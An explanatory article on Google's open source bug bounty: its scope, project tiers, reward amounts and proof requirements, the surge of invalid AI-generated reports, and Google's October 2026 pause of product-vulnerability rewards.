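# Google's open source bug bounty and its October 2026 pause

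## What the programme is and how a report is judged

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program (OSS VRP) pays outside researchers who privately report security flaws in the open source software that Google releases. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of "product vulnerabilities", which are flaws in the projects' own code and design. It blamed the pause on a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

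Open source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, is available under a licence that lets anyone read it, change it and build it into other products. Google maintains several widely used open source projects, including Go, or Golang, a programming language; Angular, a framework for building web applications; Protocol Buffers, a format in which programs exchange data; and Bazel, a tool that turns source code into finished programs. Developers outside Google seldom read this code before they use it. Their tools download it as ready-made packages, often automatically, so one flaw can end up in thousands of products.

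A security vulnerability is a mistake in code, design or configuration that lets someone do what the software ought to prevent, such as reading another user's data. A person who finds one can publish it at once, which warns users but also tells attackers about it before a fix exists. Alternatively, the finder can disclose it privately, telling the maintainers first and giving them time to fix it. A bug bounty is a promise to pay outsiders who report privately. In the rules of its general bounty for web services, Google describes private disclosure as an exchange in which it promises to respond promptly and fix bugs within a sensible time, and asks for reasonable advance notice in return. Researchers who publish early or sell the flaw through a broker usually forfeit the reward.

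Google pays outsiders to inspect code that anyone can read for free, mostly because permission to read code gives nobody a reason to spend weeks on it. Google's security engineer Vela Nava (2015) argued in *Security Reward Programs* that outside researchers find and help fix flaws on a scale the company could hardly match by other means. A year later, Vela Nava (2016) added in *Google Security Rewards* that an open offer draws on a wide range of expertise and can steer people towards difficult, slow work that might otherwise not get done. Both posts concern Google's bounties in general and predate the OSS VRP, but the reasoning also applies to public code, perhaps more strongly, since attackers can read it too. Companies that depend on open source also have little say in how its maintainers look after it, as VentureBeat pointed out when the programme opened. Google is in a better position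 than most because it maintains the projects the programme covers and can fix what outsiders find.

The offer of rewards also attracts people who want the money but have not found a bug, and someone has to read their reports too.

### The launch in August 2022

Google opened the OSS VRP on 30 August 2022. Francis Perron, who managed open source security programmes at the company, and the security engineer Krzysztof Kotowicz announced it, according to Vumetric's *Find a security hole in Google's open source* (2022). Their reason was the growth of attacks on the open source supply chain, the repositories, build tools and packages through which code reaches users. Google (2022) put that growth at 650% in one year, without giving the number of attacks, and named two incidents.

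Codecov is a company whose tools measure how much of a program its tests exercise. In 2021 attackers altered a script that Codecov distributed and stole credentials from customers who ran it. Log4j is a logging library for Java programs. A mistake in its own code, rather than tampering, let attackers run commands on other people's servers by getting those servers to log a specially crafted line of text. Google invited reports of both kinds of danger from the start, along with lesser problems such as leaked passwords. The programme would class a mistake like Log4j's in a Google library as a product vulnerability, the category that Google closed in 2026.

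Perron told Cybersecurity Dive by email that the new programme showed how important it is to reward security research in open source. Google also presented the programme as part of a $10 billion commitment to cybersecurity.

Google had been paying for bug reports since 2010. It started its bounty for web services in November of that year, and it also ran programmes for the Chrome browser, the Android operating system and other products. By the time the OSS VRP launched, these programmes had paid over $38 million for more than 13,000 submissions. In its review of 2022, Google (2023) reported that more than 100 people had taken part in the OSS VRP and had earned over $110,000.

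Google has kept adding bounty programmes. In 2025 it listed separate ones for mobile apps, browser extensions, cloud products and several other targets. The Cloud VRP covers flaws affecting Google Cloud products, which can be in the same code that the OSS VRP covers. The Patch Rewards Program pays for security improvements to open source projects rather than reports of flaws in them. Researchers don't have to pick the right programme, because Google promised at the launch to pass a misdirected report to whichever one would pay the most for it.

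### From the form to a decision

Researchers submit reports through a web form that Google uses for most of its bounties. In *Found a security vulnerability?*, Google asks people to use the form only once they have the technical details and have verified that the flaw affects others besides themselves. For the OSS VRP, the researcher selects the programme's name in the step about the bug's location and enters the address of the repository, the online store of a project's code and change history.

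The main evidence in a report is a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. In its 2025 rules for the programme, Google asked for one that its engineers could compile to see the failure, and that had been tested against a recent build of the project. It also asked for the affected version, instructions for reproducing the problem and, where one existed, a crash dump, which records a program's state when it failed. The researcher also had to describe the impact and give an attack scenario covering who the attacker might be, what access they would need beforehand and what the attack would achieve.

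An engineer cannot easily tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug without an attack scenario. For example, a program that crashes when it opens a damaged file is a nuisance if only its owner can supply the file, but the bug is a serious vulnerability if a stranger can send the file over the internet and use the crash to take control of the machine. In March 2026 Google raised the standard of proof for some projects after its staff had seen AI-generated reports with made-up ways to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

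Google then triages the report, which means checking whether it is true, new, in scope and serious. *Frequently asked questions*, an undated Google page about its bounties in general, tells researchers to expect an initial sorting within a few days. A security engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw and assess the damage it could do, which may take two weeks, or longer when the queue is full. If satisfied, the engineer files a bug with the team responsible for the product and marks the report as accepted. The reward panel usually decides within another two or three weeks.

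An accepted report may still earn nothing, because the panel can conclude that the flaw is out of scope, that the software is working as its developers intended, or that someone else reported the problem earlier. Google uses the priority assigned at triage only to order the queue, not to set the reward. When engineers close a report without accepting it, they explain why, and the researcher can reply on the same report to contest the decision.

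Most submissions never reach the panel. Google has estimated that about 90% of what arrives through its reporting form has little or no practical significance for security. The estimate predates the pause and does not separate out the OSS VRP, so it is not that programme's own failure rate, but it does mean that Google's reviewers were used to rejecting most of what they read. Some of those reports came from software long before language models could write them. Google's *Verify the output of the tools* describes a researcher who wrote at length about the dangers of SQL injection, a way of inserting unauthorised commands into a database, because a scanner had flagged a page. The researcher had not checked that the flaw existed. Google received more than 80 reports of SQL injection in 2014 and gave no reward or credit for any of them.

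A successful report from the end of 2025 moved quickly by comparison. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, describes a flaw in the automation around Angular's code that could have given an attacker a route into the framework. The Angular team introduced the mistake on 10 December, and adnanthekhan reported it the next day. Google accepted the report and switched off the faulty automation on 12 December, and marked the flaw as fixed on 21 December. The panel announced its decision on 28 January 2026, seven weeks after the report. It classed the flaw as a supply chain compromise in a flagship project and awarded $31,337, the top of the programme's published scale. The researcher sent Google a draft account in February and published it on 3 March.

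An earlier case followed a similar timetable. The security company Cycode reported a flaw in Bazel's automation on 1 November 2023, and Google started its review on 7 November and pushed a first repair the next day. Google finished the work on 5 December and paid $13,337 about a week later, according to SC Magazine's *Google supply chain bug patched in code-testing tool Bazel*. Both flaws threatened projects that many other developers rely on, and Google looks at urgent reports first, so it is hard to estimate from these cases how long an ambiguous report about a minor library would wait.

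### How the panel sets a reward

The panel is a group of senior staff from Google's product security team who meet every week. *Our Rewards Philosophy* describes the panel's work for the general bounty and says the basics are the same for Google's other bounties. Members start from the most dangerous attack they can think of that would use the flaw. If it is worse than the one the researcher described, they raise the score. They lower the score if the attack would depend on another bug that nobody has found yet, or on a victim doing something very unlikely.

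This is generous to researchers, who can earn the full reward for a flaw without working out all its consequences. It also leaves part of the analysis to Google's staff. A report with little detail may describe a real flaw that deserves a large reward, so a reviewer cannot safely dismiss a report just because it explains the danger badly.

Several other rules limit what Google pays for a single mistake. The panel normally pays once per root cause, however many symptoms a researcher lists. Google gives the example of a service that has accidentally switched off its protection against forged requests. Every page of the service may be open to attack, but the panel would pay only for the most serious instance. Under the general bounty's rules, only the first person to report a flaw qualifies, although the panel sometimes rewards a later report that helps engineers reach a better or faster fix.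 A quorum has to vote and agree before Google pays, which can cause delays. If the members remain unsure of the impact, they choose the higher amount. Google says they consider only security impact, not bad publicity or legal risk.

Researchers can donate their rewards to an established charity, and Google will double the donation at its discretion. Google gives rewards unclaimed after twelve months to a charity it chooses. Google employees cannot collect rewards, and neither can staff at partner companies who develop the software the programme covers. Google cannot pay people in sanctioned territories, and it has stopped paying anyone in Russia.

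Google describes the OSS VRP as "an experimental and discretionary rewards program" and keeps the final say on whether to pay for any report, so researchers look for flaws without a promise of payment. The pause of October 2026 may have disappointed people with work in progress, but Google had already given notice that it could cancel the whole programme at any time.

### The size of the programme

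Across all its bounties Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 researchers the year before, according to heise online's *Google*. In Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company called the total an all-time high. Not all of its bounty work depends on strangers filling in a form: at four invitation-only hacking events that year, researchers filed around 380 reports and earned roughly $2.9 million. Payments since 2010 had reached $81.6 million, as SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* recorded, along with these figures for individual programmes:

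| Programme | Rewards in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | over $3.7 million |
| Cloud | over $3.5 million |
| Android and Google devices | over $2.9 million |
| AI | over $890,000 |
| Abuse (misuse of Google's services, excluding AI) | $482,000 |
| OSS VRP | over $327,000 |

The OSS VRP thus accounted for about 2% of the money. It also received few reports. Researchers submitted 192 in 2025, according to heise online, and 62 of them earned a reward. The other 130 were not necessarily false, because Google also pays nothing for duplicates or for real flaws in projects it ranks as low priority. The Cloud VRP handled 1,774 reports in the same year. The OSS VRP averaged fewer than four a week, so even a modest number of people using automated tools could multiply its workload in 2026.

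## Which projects and which kinds of flaw were covered

The OSS VRP received few reports for the amount of code it covered. Over the past 15 years Google has created more than 15,000 public repositories on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Google still maintains more than 5,000 of them, according to its *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world* (2026). The programme ranks these projects by importance and sorts flaws into three classes. Google closed only one of these classes in October 2026.

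### Repositories and their settings

Under its 2025 rules, Google accepted reports about the latest versions of open source software in the public repositories of GitHub organisations it owns and in selected repositories on other platforms. A GitHub organisation is a shared account that holds a group of repositories. At the launch, Google gave Google, GoogleAPIs and GoogleCloudPlatform as examples, but some of its projects have organisations under their own names, including Angular and Flank, a Google tool that runs tests of mobile apps.

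Only the latest versions count, so researchers cannot collect a reward for a flaw that Google has already fixed, even if many companies still run the old release. If a project is closely linked to Google's cloud or AI products, Google sends reports about it to the Cloud VRP or the AI VRP instead, as Poireault (2026) explained in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

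The programme covers a repository's settings as well as its code. Some settings control who may change the code. Others give permissions to GitHub applications, which are programs that act on a repository on the team's behalf. The most important settings for this programme are the workflows of GitHub Actions, a service that runs a team's scripts whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone proposing a change. Teams use workflows to test, package and publish their code. A workflow often needs passwords or keys to do this, so a mistake in one can let a stranger alter a project whose own code has no flaws.

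### Other people's code and other people's services

Most software relies on packages written by other people, known as dependencies. The programme covers flaws in dependencies too, because they can endanger the users of a Google project as much as mistakes by Google's own developers. Under the 2025 rules, researchers had to report the flaw to the dependency's owner first, make sure the owner fixed it, and then wait at least 30 days after the fix came out before telling Google. Google explained that it wants to hear about flaws in its own code before anyone else does, and that other authors should have the same advantage.

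Researchers also had to show that an attacker could trigger the flaw through Google's code. Suppose a Google tool uses an outside library to read pictures, and someone finds a flaw in the part of the library that handles animations. If the tool only accepts still pictures, an attacker can't reach the flaw through it, and the researcher has no claim. Many automated checkers only compare the version numbers of a project's dependencies with a list of known flaws, which isn't enough to show that an attacker could trigger the flaw.

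The 30-day waiting period can conflict with the restriction to latest versions. If Google's developers update the dependency during that time, the latest version of their project no longer contains the flaw. Google did not explain in the rules whether the researcher could still collect a reward.

Google excluded flaws in the outside services that its teams use to store, build and distribute code, including GitHub, because it cannot authorize researchers to probe other companies' systems. It accepted reports about how its own staff had configured or connected those services. The attack on Angular that adnanthekhan reported in December 2025 relied partly on the way GitHub saves files for reuse between workflows. The report qualified because Google's developers had written the workflow that would have let a stranger tamper with the saved files.

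Typosquatting and dependency confusion generally did not qualify. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one and waits for someone to mistype. In dependency confusion, the attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one, hoping the company's build tools will fetch the wrong package. Anybody can register a confusing name, so Google wanted researchers to show how the attack would compromise the packages Google sends to users.

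In its rules, Google also told researchers not to overload its services or spam people, asked them to test on their own machines where possible, and discouraged tools that automatically generate a lot of traffic. It set no similar limit on how many reports a person could file or on using software to write them.

### Project tiers

Google sorted its projects into three tiers in the 2025 rules. The flagship tier held projects that Google considered particularly sensitive. At the launch these were Go, Angular, Bazel, Protocol Buffers and the Fuchsia operating system, and Google said it planned to add more. It published no formula for choosing them. Other developers use most of them to make their own software, so a compromised flagship could affect many other programs. Cycode, the company that reported a flaw in Bazel in 2023, listed Kubernetes, Uber, LinkedIn and another flagship project, Angular,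 among Bazel's users.

The standard tier was the default for every repository that Google had not placed elsewhere. According to Google, a typical standard project met all of these conditions:

- Its developers were still working on it and accepting changes.
- It contained a library, a framework or a finished product.
- Its packages were available from a popular registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.
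- Its releases were stable, or close to it.

Google acknowledged that this tier contained many very different projects, and it varied the rewards within the tier based on each project's importance.

Low-priority projects were small, experimental or otherwise marginal, and Google paid nothing for flaws in them. Google identified them by some combination of few or no users, no active development, no automated build system, and a label such as "sample" or "not an official Google product". Documentation websites and code that accompanied research papers were usually in this tier, as was anything in the organisations that Google uses for interns' work and archived projects.

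These descriptions left room for judgement because Google presented them as typical features rather than strict tests. For example, an active, widely used project that doesn't publish packages has some but not all of the features typical of the standard tier.

By 2026 Google had moved to four tiers, OT0 to OT3. Markovic reported that OT0 is the flagship tier and OT3 the low-priority tier, and Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, identified OT2 as the standard tier. OT1 must therefore sit between flagship and standard, but neither journalist gave Google's criteria for it. According to Rudra, Google demanded stronger evidence for certain flaws in its top two tiers in March 2026, and in April it stopped rewarding product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3. From April until the pause, then, a researcher could apparently still earn money for a product vulnerability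 in an OT1 project but not in an OT2 one. Google keeps a directory about repository tiers on GitHub, where researchers may be able to look up a project's tier.

A report's tier can depend on which project an attacker could reach, not only on which repository contains the mistake. In the Angular case, the faulty workflow was in a separate repository for the team's development tools, and adnanthekhan considered that repository unimportant. Google's panel still labelled the report OT0, because an attacker could have reached Angular itself from there.

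### The three classes of flaw

A change to an open source project usually goes through several steps before it reaches users. A developer proposes it, a colleague reviews it, and the team adds it to the main branch, the official copy of the code. Automated workflows then build packages from the main branch, often sign them cryptographically to prove where they came from, and upload them to a registry. Other developers' tools download the packages from there.

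A **supply chain compromise** is a flaw that would let an attacker interfere with this process and alter the source code or the packages. Google gave examples from almost every step, including the ability to change the main branch, mistakes in GitHub Actions workflows, insecure build systems, leaked credentials for publishing packages and stolen signing keys. An attacker with a publishing credential could upload a new version of a Google library containing code that steals passwords. Other developers' tools would find it under the library's usual name and install it. The malicious code would then run on those developers' computers, and the developers might pass it on to their own customers. Checking the signature would not protect them if the attacker had also stolen the signing key, or had altered the code before Google signed it.

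A **product vulnerability** needs no tampering, because the mistake is already in the software that Google meant to publish. The 2025 rules defined it as a design or implementation issue "substantially affecting the confidentiality or integrity of user data" in software that uses Google's code. Google gave several examples, which cause harm in different ways:

- *Memory corruption* often starts with a program that trusts a file too much. The file might claim to contain 100 bytes of data when it really contains 1,000. If the program sets aside space for 100 bytes and copies everything in, the rest overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take over the program.
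- *A failed sanitizer* lets dangerous text through. A sanitizer is a function that removes harmful code from text, such as a comment that a stranger has posted on a website. If it misses something, the stranger's code runs in the browser of everyone who reads the comment.
- *Path traversal* lets an attacker escape from a folder. A program that should only open files in one folder accepts a file name containing instructions to go up a level, and the attacker reads or overwrites files elsewhere on the machine.
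- *Bad defaults and insecure examples* spread when developers leave a setting alone or copy code from Google's documentation into their own products.

The definition mentions confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which is whether a service keeps working. A flaw that lets an attacker crash a server therefore doesn't fit the definition unless the attacker can also read or change data. Memory corruption often first appears as a crash, and working out whether an attacker could do more with it can take much longer than causing the crash.

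**Other security issues** are problems that Google wants to know about but does not regard as technical vulnerabilities. They include weak passwords on outside build services, credentials in publicly accessible backups, and installation instructions that put a project's own developers at risk. Insecure code examples in documentation are instead classed as product vulnerabilities, because they end up in software that other people use.

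### Product vulnerability or supply chain compromise?

The distinction between these two classes became especially important in October 2026, because Google stopped accepting reports for one of them. In most cases, a flaw is a supply chain compromise if the attacker has to change what Google publishes, and a product vulnerability if the attacker exploits a mistake in something Google published as intended.

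A supply chain attack that plants a malicious package can harm everyone who installs it, while a product vulnerability in a file reader mainly harms people whose applications open files from strangers. To judge a product vulnerability, a reviewer has to consider how other companies use the library, which Google often can't see. A supply chain report can be easier to check because the researcher may be able to show Google a credential they obtained, but some of these reports also depend on a long argument about what an attacker could do next.

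Google's rules use "supply chain" more narrowly than people usually do. A mistake like the one in Log4j falls outside the term, and a flaw in Bazel might too. Suppose a mistake in Bazel's own code let an attacker alter other companies' programs while Bazel was building them. Those companies would probably, and reasonably, call this a supply chain attack. But the attacker would not have changed Bazel's source code or its packages, so the wording of the rules suggests a product vulnerability.

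### A workflow that leaks a token

*OSS VRP*, Google's overview page for the programme, includes among its examples of valid reports a workflow that runs on a pull request and leaks a token with write access to the main branch. A pull request is a proposed change, which on most public projects anyone with a GitHub account can submit. A token is a string of characters that programs use like a password. If a workflow runs a stranger's proposed code, perhaps to test it, while holding the team's token, that code can copy the token. The stranger can then use it to change the main branch without review. This is a supply chain compromise, even if the project's own code has no flaws.

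*An Obscure Actions Workflow Vulnerability in Google's Flank* (adnanthekhan, 2024) describes a flaw of this kind that Flank had for more than three years. Anyone with a GitHub account could have obtained a write-access token and credentials for an account that Google's software uses. The researcher reported the flaw on 27 February 2024, and Google accepted the report the next day. The panel classed it as a supply chain compromise in a standard project and awarded $7,500 on 5 March, six days before Google fixed the workflow.

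adnanthekhan did much of the searching with a custom-written scanner that could go through 20,000 to 30,000 repositories in a few hours and pick out roughly 2,000 for a closer look. About 70% of those were false alarms, but the researcher could dismiss most of them at a glance. The researcher also tested the Flank flaw before reporting it, so Google received one report with a working demonstration and didn't have to sort through the false alarms.

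The token's permissions matter. In the later Angular case, the faulty workflow had a token that could only read public code, and no other secrets. A stranger could run commands in it but could not do any obvious damage. The researcher, adnanthekhan, believed that Google would have paid nothing for a report that stopped there, and so used the faulty workflow to reach a second one and obtain a credential for the Angular team's automation account. That account could not change Angular's main branch either, so adnanthekhan studied the team's public review procedures and explained how an attacker could use the account to get a malicious change past the reviewers.

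The researcher listed ten steps from the original mistake to malicious code in Angular and demonstrated the first three. Carrying out the rest would have meant attacking a live project. Google accepted the argument for the remaining steps, which was generous but sensible, because requiring a full demonstration would reward people for going further into its systems than they need to. As a result, Google's reviewers sometimes have to judge an attack that nobody has tested from start to finish.

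The flaw that Cycode found in Bazel is harder to classify because it involved a dependency. A Bazel workflow used an Action, a reusable component for GitHub Actions, that an attacker could trick into running malicious commands. The attacker could then have inserted code into Bazel itself, so the likely harm was a supply chain compromise however the flaw is classified. If an outside developer had maintained the component, the dependency rule would have required Cycode to contact that developer first and then wait. Google's staff made the repairs, so they evidently treated the problem as their own.

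### An Angular binding that ignores a sandbox

Another example in Google's overview also concerns Angular but falls on the other side of the boundary. Websites often display a page from somewhere else, such as an advertisement or a video player, inside a frame. The developer can add a "sandbox" attribute to the frame, which makes the browser restrict what the page inside it can do. Angular's binding feature fills in attributes like this from a program's data. In Google's example, Angular handles the binding insecurely and ignores the sandbox attribute, so the restrictions may not protect the user.

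The page in the frame might then be able to run an attacker's code as if it were part of the surrounding website, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Depending on the website, the code might read private messages or act in the user's name. The flaw fits the definition of a product vulnerability because it is in Angular as Google intended to release it, and nobody has altered the source code or packages. The website's developer isn't to blame, because they asked for the sandbox and relied on Angular to apply it.

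### A password in an employee's personal files

Programmers often publish their personal configuration files, known as dotfiles, so they can set up a new computer quickly. An employee might do this and forget that one file contains a credential with write access to a Google project. A stranger who finds the credential could change the project's code, as they could with the token from a faulty workflow.

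Google still listed this case under other security issues, presumably because no Google workflow or setting has failed. But it also listed leaked credentials for publishing packages as a supply chain compromise, so if the employee's dotfiles contained such a credential, the report would fit both categories. The choice of category would affect the reward. For a flagship project, even the lowest typical payment for a supply chain compromise was about three times the payment for a report in the other category.

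Finding a stray password usually takes less skill than finding a flaw in a complicated workflow, which is a reason to put it in the lower class. But Google says it bases rewards on the most dangerous attack its panel can think of, and an attacker can do just as much damage with a password from an employee's personal files. Under the rules, the panel decides the final amount, so it could pay more than usual for a particularly dangerous leak.

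### An application that passes unsafe input

Google excluded flaws whose root cause lies in the way other software uses its libraries. For example, some library functions are safe only if the developer cleans the input first. Suppose Google clearly documents this, but the developer of a shopping website passes customers' text straight to such a function. An attacker types a harmful command into the search box and steals other customers' details. Although the attack uses Google's code, a report of it would not normally qualify, and the researcher should tell the website's owner instead.

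If Google had offered the function as a way to clean text, and the function had missed the harmful command, the failure would instead be a product vulnerability. The same would be true if the website's developer had copied an unsafe example from Google's documentation. Google also takes responsibility for bad defaults, but not for developers who configure its libraries insecurely.

This exclusion is reasonable because Google can't repair other companies' applications, and some functions have to accept input exactly as they receive it, since only the application's developer knows what the input should contain. But developers don't always read the documentation. If many of them misuse a function in the same way, a researcher could reasonably argue that the function has a design flaw, and the definition of a product vulnerability includes design flaws.

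Reports of this kind are also easy to produce in large numbers. A scanner can trace untrusted text into a dangerous function and flag it without taking the documentation into account. A reviewer then has to read the documentation, and perhaps the application's code, to find out whether Google ever promised to make that text safe.

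## What Google paid, and how the terms tightened in 2026

The reward for a report depended on the project's tier and the class of flaw. In its 2025 rules, Google gave these typical amounts, which applied in September of that year:

| Class of flaw | Flagship projects | Standard projects | Low-priority projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | $3,133.70 to $31,337 | $1,337 to $13,337 | nothing |
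| Product vulnerability | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 | nothing |
| Other security issue | $1,000 | $500 | nothing |

The strange figures are an old hackers' joke. In a slang that replaces letters with digits, 1337 spells "leet", short for "elite", and 31337 spells "eleet".

Google wrote in the rules that it welcomed reports of supply chain compromises "first and foremost", and it offered the most money for them. In both paying tiers, the top reward for a supply chain compromise was more than four times that for a product vulnerability. The project's importance made less difference, with the maximum for either class of flaw about 2.4 times as high in a flagship project as in a standard one. Google would therefore pay up to $13,337 for a way to tamper with an ordinary library, but typically no more than $7,500 for a serious mistake in the code of Go or Angular.

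At the bottom of the scale, a minor product vulnerability in a flagship project could earn $500, while Google paid $1,000 for a leaked password that gave access to the same project. Google evidently expected some product vulnerabilities to be real but not very important.

These were typical amounts, and the panel could go outside them. It could pay more for an unusually severe flaw, add about $1,000 for a clever one, or decide that a single report described several bugs.

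News stories about the programme often give its payment range without this breakdown. TechRadar's *Google will now pay bounties for open source software bugs* said in 2022 that readers could earn up to $31,337 "for finding a bug". In October 2026, Poireault gave a range of $100 to $31,337, depending on the severity of the flaw and the importance of the project. Neither mentioned that the top figure was for supply chain compromises. A reader could easily conclude that the October pause removed a $31,337 reward, but the typical maximum for the reports it stopped was $7,500 even before Google tightened the rules.

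The programme's 2025 results also suggest that supply chain reports earned much of the money. Rewarded reports earned an average of about $5,300. That average would be hard to reach with product vulnerabilities alone, since most of Google's projects were not flagships and a product vulnerability in a standard project typically earned at most $3,133.70.

### The proof requirement of March 2026

In March 2026 Google's engineers wrote on the company's Bug Hunters blog that AI-generated reports were flooding the programme, and they changed what researchers had to send. According to Rudra, anyone reporting memory corruption in the top two tiers, OT0 and OT1, now had to either reproduce the flaw through an existing OSS-Fuzz target or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged. In a slightly looser summary quoted by CSO Online, Google asked for "higher-quality proof (like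 OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch) for certain tiers". The word "like" might have left room for other evidence of the same quality.

Memory corruption mostly affects programs written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to track where each piece of data starts and ends. A program that has overwritten the wrong bytes often keeps running. The mistake may be harmless if the program never reads those bytes again, but if they held the address of the next instruction, an attacker can control what the program does next.

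The same kind of mistake can thus be harmless or disastrous, and it takes a reviewer a long time to find out which. Suppose a report points to a line that copies data without checking its length. The reviewer has to look at every function that leads to that line, because one of them may have checked the length already, and then work out whether an attacker's data can reach the line. A language model can find the suspicious line and write a convincing description of an attack in much less time than this checking takes.

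Many product vulnerabilities fell outside the new requirement. Angular is written in TypeScript, Bazel is mostly in Java, and Go prevents most memory corruption. Of the flagships that Google named at the launch, Fuchsia and the C++ version of Protocol Buffers were the most likely to have memory corruption flaws. A researcher who found a flaw in Angular's HTML sanitizer, for example, did not need either new kind of proof.

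### How a fuzz target works

Fuzzing means testing a program by giving it large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for important open source projects, including many maintained outside Google. According to Google (2024), the service had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

A fuzzer can't test a library by itself, because a library is a collection of functions waiting for some other program to use them. A fuzz target, also known as a harness, is a short piece of code that fills this gap. For a library that reads pictures, the target would take a block of bytes, hand it to the library as if it were a picture, and clean up afterwards. The fuzzer then repeats a cycle:

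1. It takes an input from its collection, which might begin with a few genuine pictures, and changes some of the bytes.
2. It runs the target on the altered input and records which parts of the library's code were used.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and will alter it further in later rounds.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the failure.

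Memory corruption often causes no visible failure, so developers build the library with a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each block of memory. As soon as the program touches one of these zones, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the line of code responsible.

A researcher would meet Google's requirement by sending the input and naming the target. An engineer could then run the target on that input and see within minutes whether AddressSanitizer stopped the program.

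The 2025 rules already called for a proof of concept that Google could compile and run, but the researcher wrote that program, and a badly written one can create the flaw it is meant to demonstrate. Suppose a picture library takes a block of data and its length. A researcher's program supplies 100 bytes but gives the length as 1,000. The library reads past the end of the block, and AddressSanitizer reports an error. The crash is real, but the mistake is in the researcher's program, and no attacker could cause the crash by sending someone a picture. A language model told to produce a crash can easily write a program like this, and the person using it may not notice the mistake.

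A researcher who uses an existing fuzz target controls only the input bytes, much like an attacker who sends a file. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, which cover separate payments for improving the service, require developers to put their fuzz targets in the project's own repository. A researcher therefore can't change the target to get the desired result without the engineer noticing that the two versions differ.

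But existing fuzz targets also contain mistakes. FuzzingBrain, a project that uses AI to write fuzz targets, audited 586 of those in use on OSS-Fuzz. Its team reported proposing 53 corrections, 45 of which had been verified or merged, and identifying 14 false positives. Some crashes that pass the OSS-Fuzz test will therefore come from a faulty target. Others will be real but only stop a program, which doesn't meet Google's definition of a product vulnerability. The reviewer still has to judge the damage, but no longer has to spend a day finding out that a reported crash isn't real.

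### What the OSS-Fuzz test would miss

The obvious gap is code that no existing target reaches. In 2024 Google used language models to write new targets for projects on OSS-Fuzz, and these targets led to the discovery of 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Google said it could not have found any of the 26 without the new targets, according to SC Media, and that the work had extended testing to more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. If a researcher had found a flaw of this kind in a Google project by reading the code, the old targets would not have reproduced it.

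The researcher could write a new target and offer it to the project. Google pays for this work, offering up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in the share of a project's code that OSS-Fuzz tests, with a limit of $5,000 per project. But the maintainers would have to accept the target before it counted as an existing one, and they might have good reasons to take their time.

Fuzz targets are also poorly suited to finding some kinds of flaw. A target that handles one message at a time won't reveal a mistake that appears only when a server receives three messages in an unusual order. Mistakes that depend on two parts of a program running at the same moment may show up only once in a million attempts. Other mistakes appear only with settings the target doesn't use.

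OSS-Fuzz runs the existing targets all day, so Google has probably already found any flaw that is easy to reach through those targets. Researchers would mostly be left with flaws in places where the fuzzer gets stuck, which happens fairly often. Google's Fuzz Introspector tool looks for complicated code that blocks a fuzzer and suggests new targets, Arghire reported for SecurityWeek.

A simple example of such a block is a checksum, a number stored in a file that a program recalculates from the rest of the file to detect damage. If the checksum is 32 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, and a nearly correct guess usually gets the fuzzer no further into the code than any other wrong guess. Someone who has read the code can calculate the right checksum and put it in the file. So skilled people, and AI models that read code well, could still find flaws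 that would pass the test.

### What a merged patch proves

The other route was a patch that maintainers had merged into the project's official code. A stranger can propose a change to a Google project but can't approve it. Maintainers know how the rest of the program uses the function being patched, and they have to maintain whatever they accept, so there is a fair chance they will reject a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist.

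Maintainers' approval is weaker evidence that the flaw was dangerous. They often accept an extra length check because it is tidy and has almost no downside, even when they know no attacker could reach the code. Google's panel would still have to decide whether the patch fixed a vulnerability or just improved the program.

Writing a patch also takes less work than it used to. Google has begun attaching automatically written patches to OSS-Fuzz reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. During the trial phase, its engineers review each patch before maintainers see it, according to Google's *From finding to fixing*. If a model can write a plausible patch for a few dollars, nearly all the evidence that a patch is useful comes from the maintainers' decision to merge it.

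That decision can take a long time even when the flaw is real. Trail of Bits, a security company that has been using AI to find and fix bugs in open source projects, publishes a running count. At one point in 2026 it had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, fixes for another 213 were waiting, and the company listed the remaining 1,357 as reported and confirmed. If Google had applied its merged-patch test to those reports that day, fewer than a quarter would have passed. The count includes reports that maintainers had closed, so some may not have been bugs, and Google's best-staffed projects may well merge fixes faster.

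Secrecy is another problem, because a researcher who proposes a fix in a public repository shows everyone where the flaw is. GitHub lets maintainers work on a fix in private, but they would first have to read the researcher's report and believe it, which is the work Google was trying to avoid. Most maintainers of Google's flagship projects are Google employees, so the merged-patch route probably moved some of the checking from the security team to the developers.

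The advantage of both routes was that someone other than the researcher would have tested the claim or could test it quickly. Google was making similar changes to its other bounties that spring. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company's announcement of new terms for Android and Chrome, in which Google said AI had made it much easier to explain a bug's cause and propose a fix once someone had a test case. Google now wanted reports with concrete proof, and it had less reason to pay for long written analysis that a model could produce.

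### Did Google ban AI-generated reports?

Google had not banned AI-generated reports from the programme, although many people read in March that it had. The story seems to have started with an InfoWorld article, which CSO Online republished on 20 March under the headline "Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google". The article opened by stating that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. Two paragraphs later it quoted Google's actual sentence, which contains a request for better proof in certain tiers but no ban on AI-generated reports.

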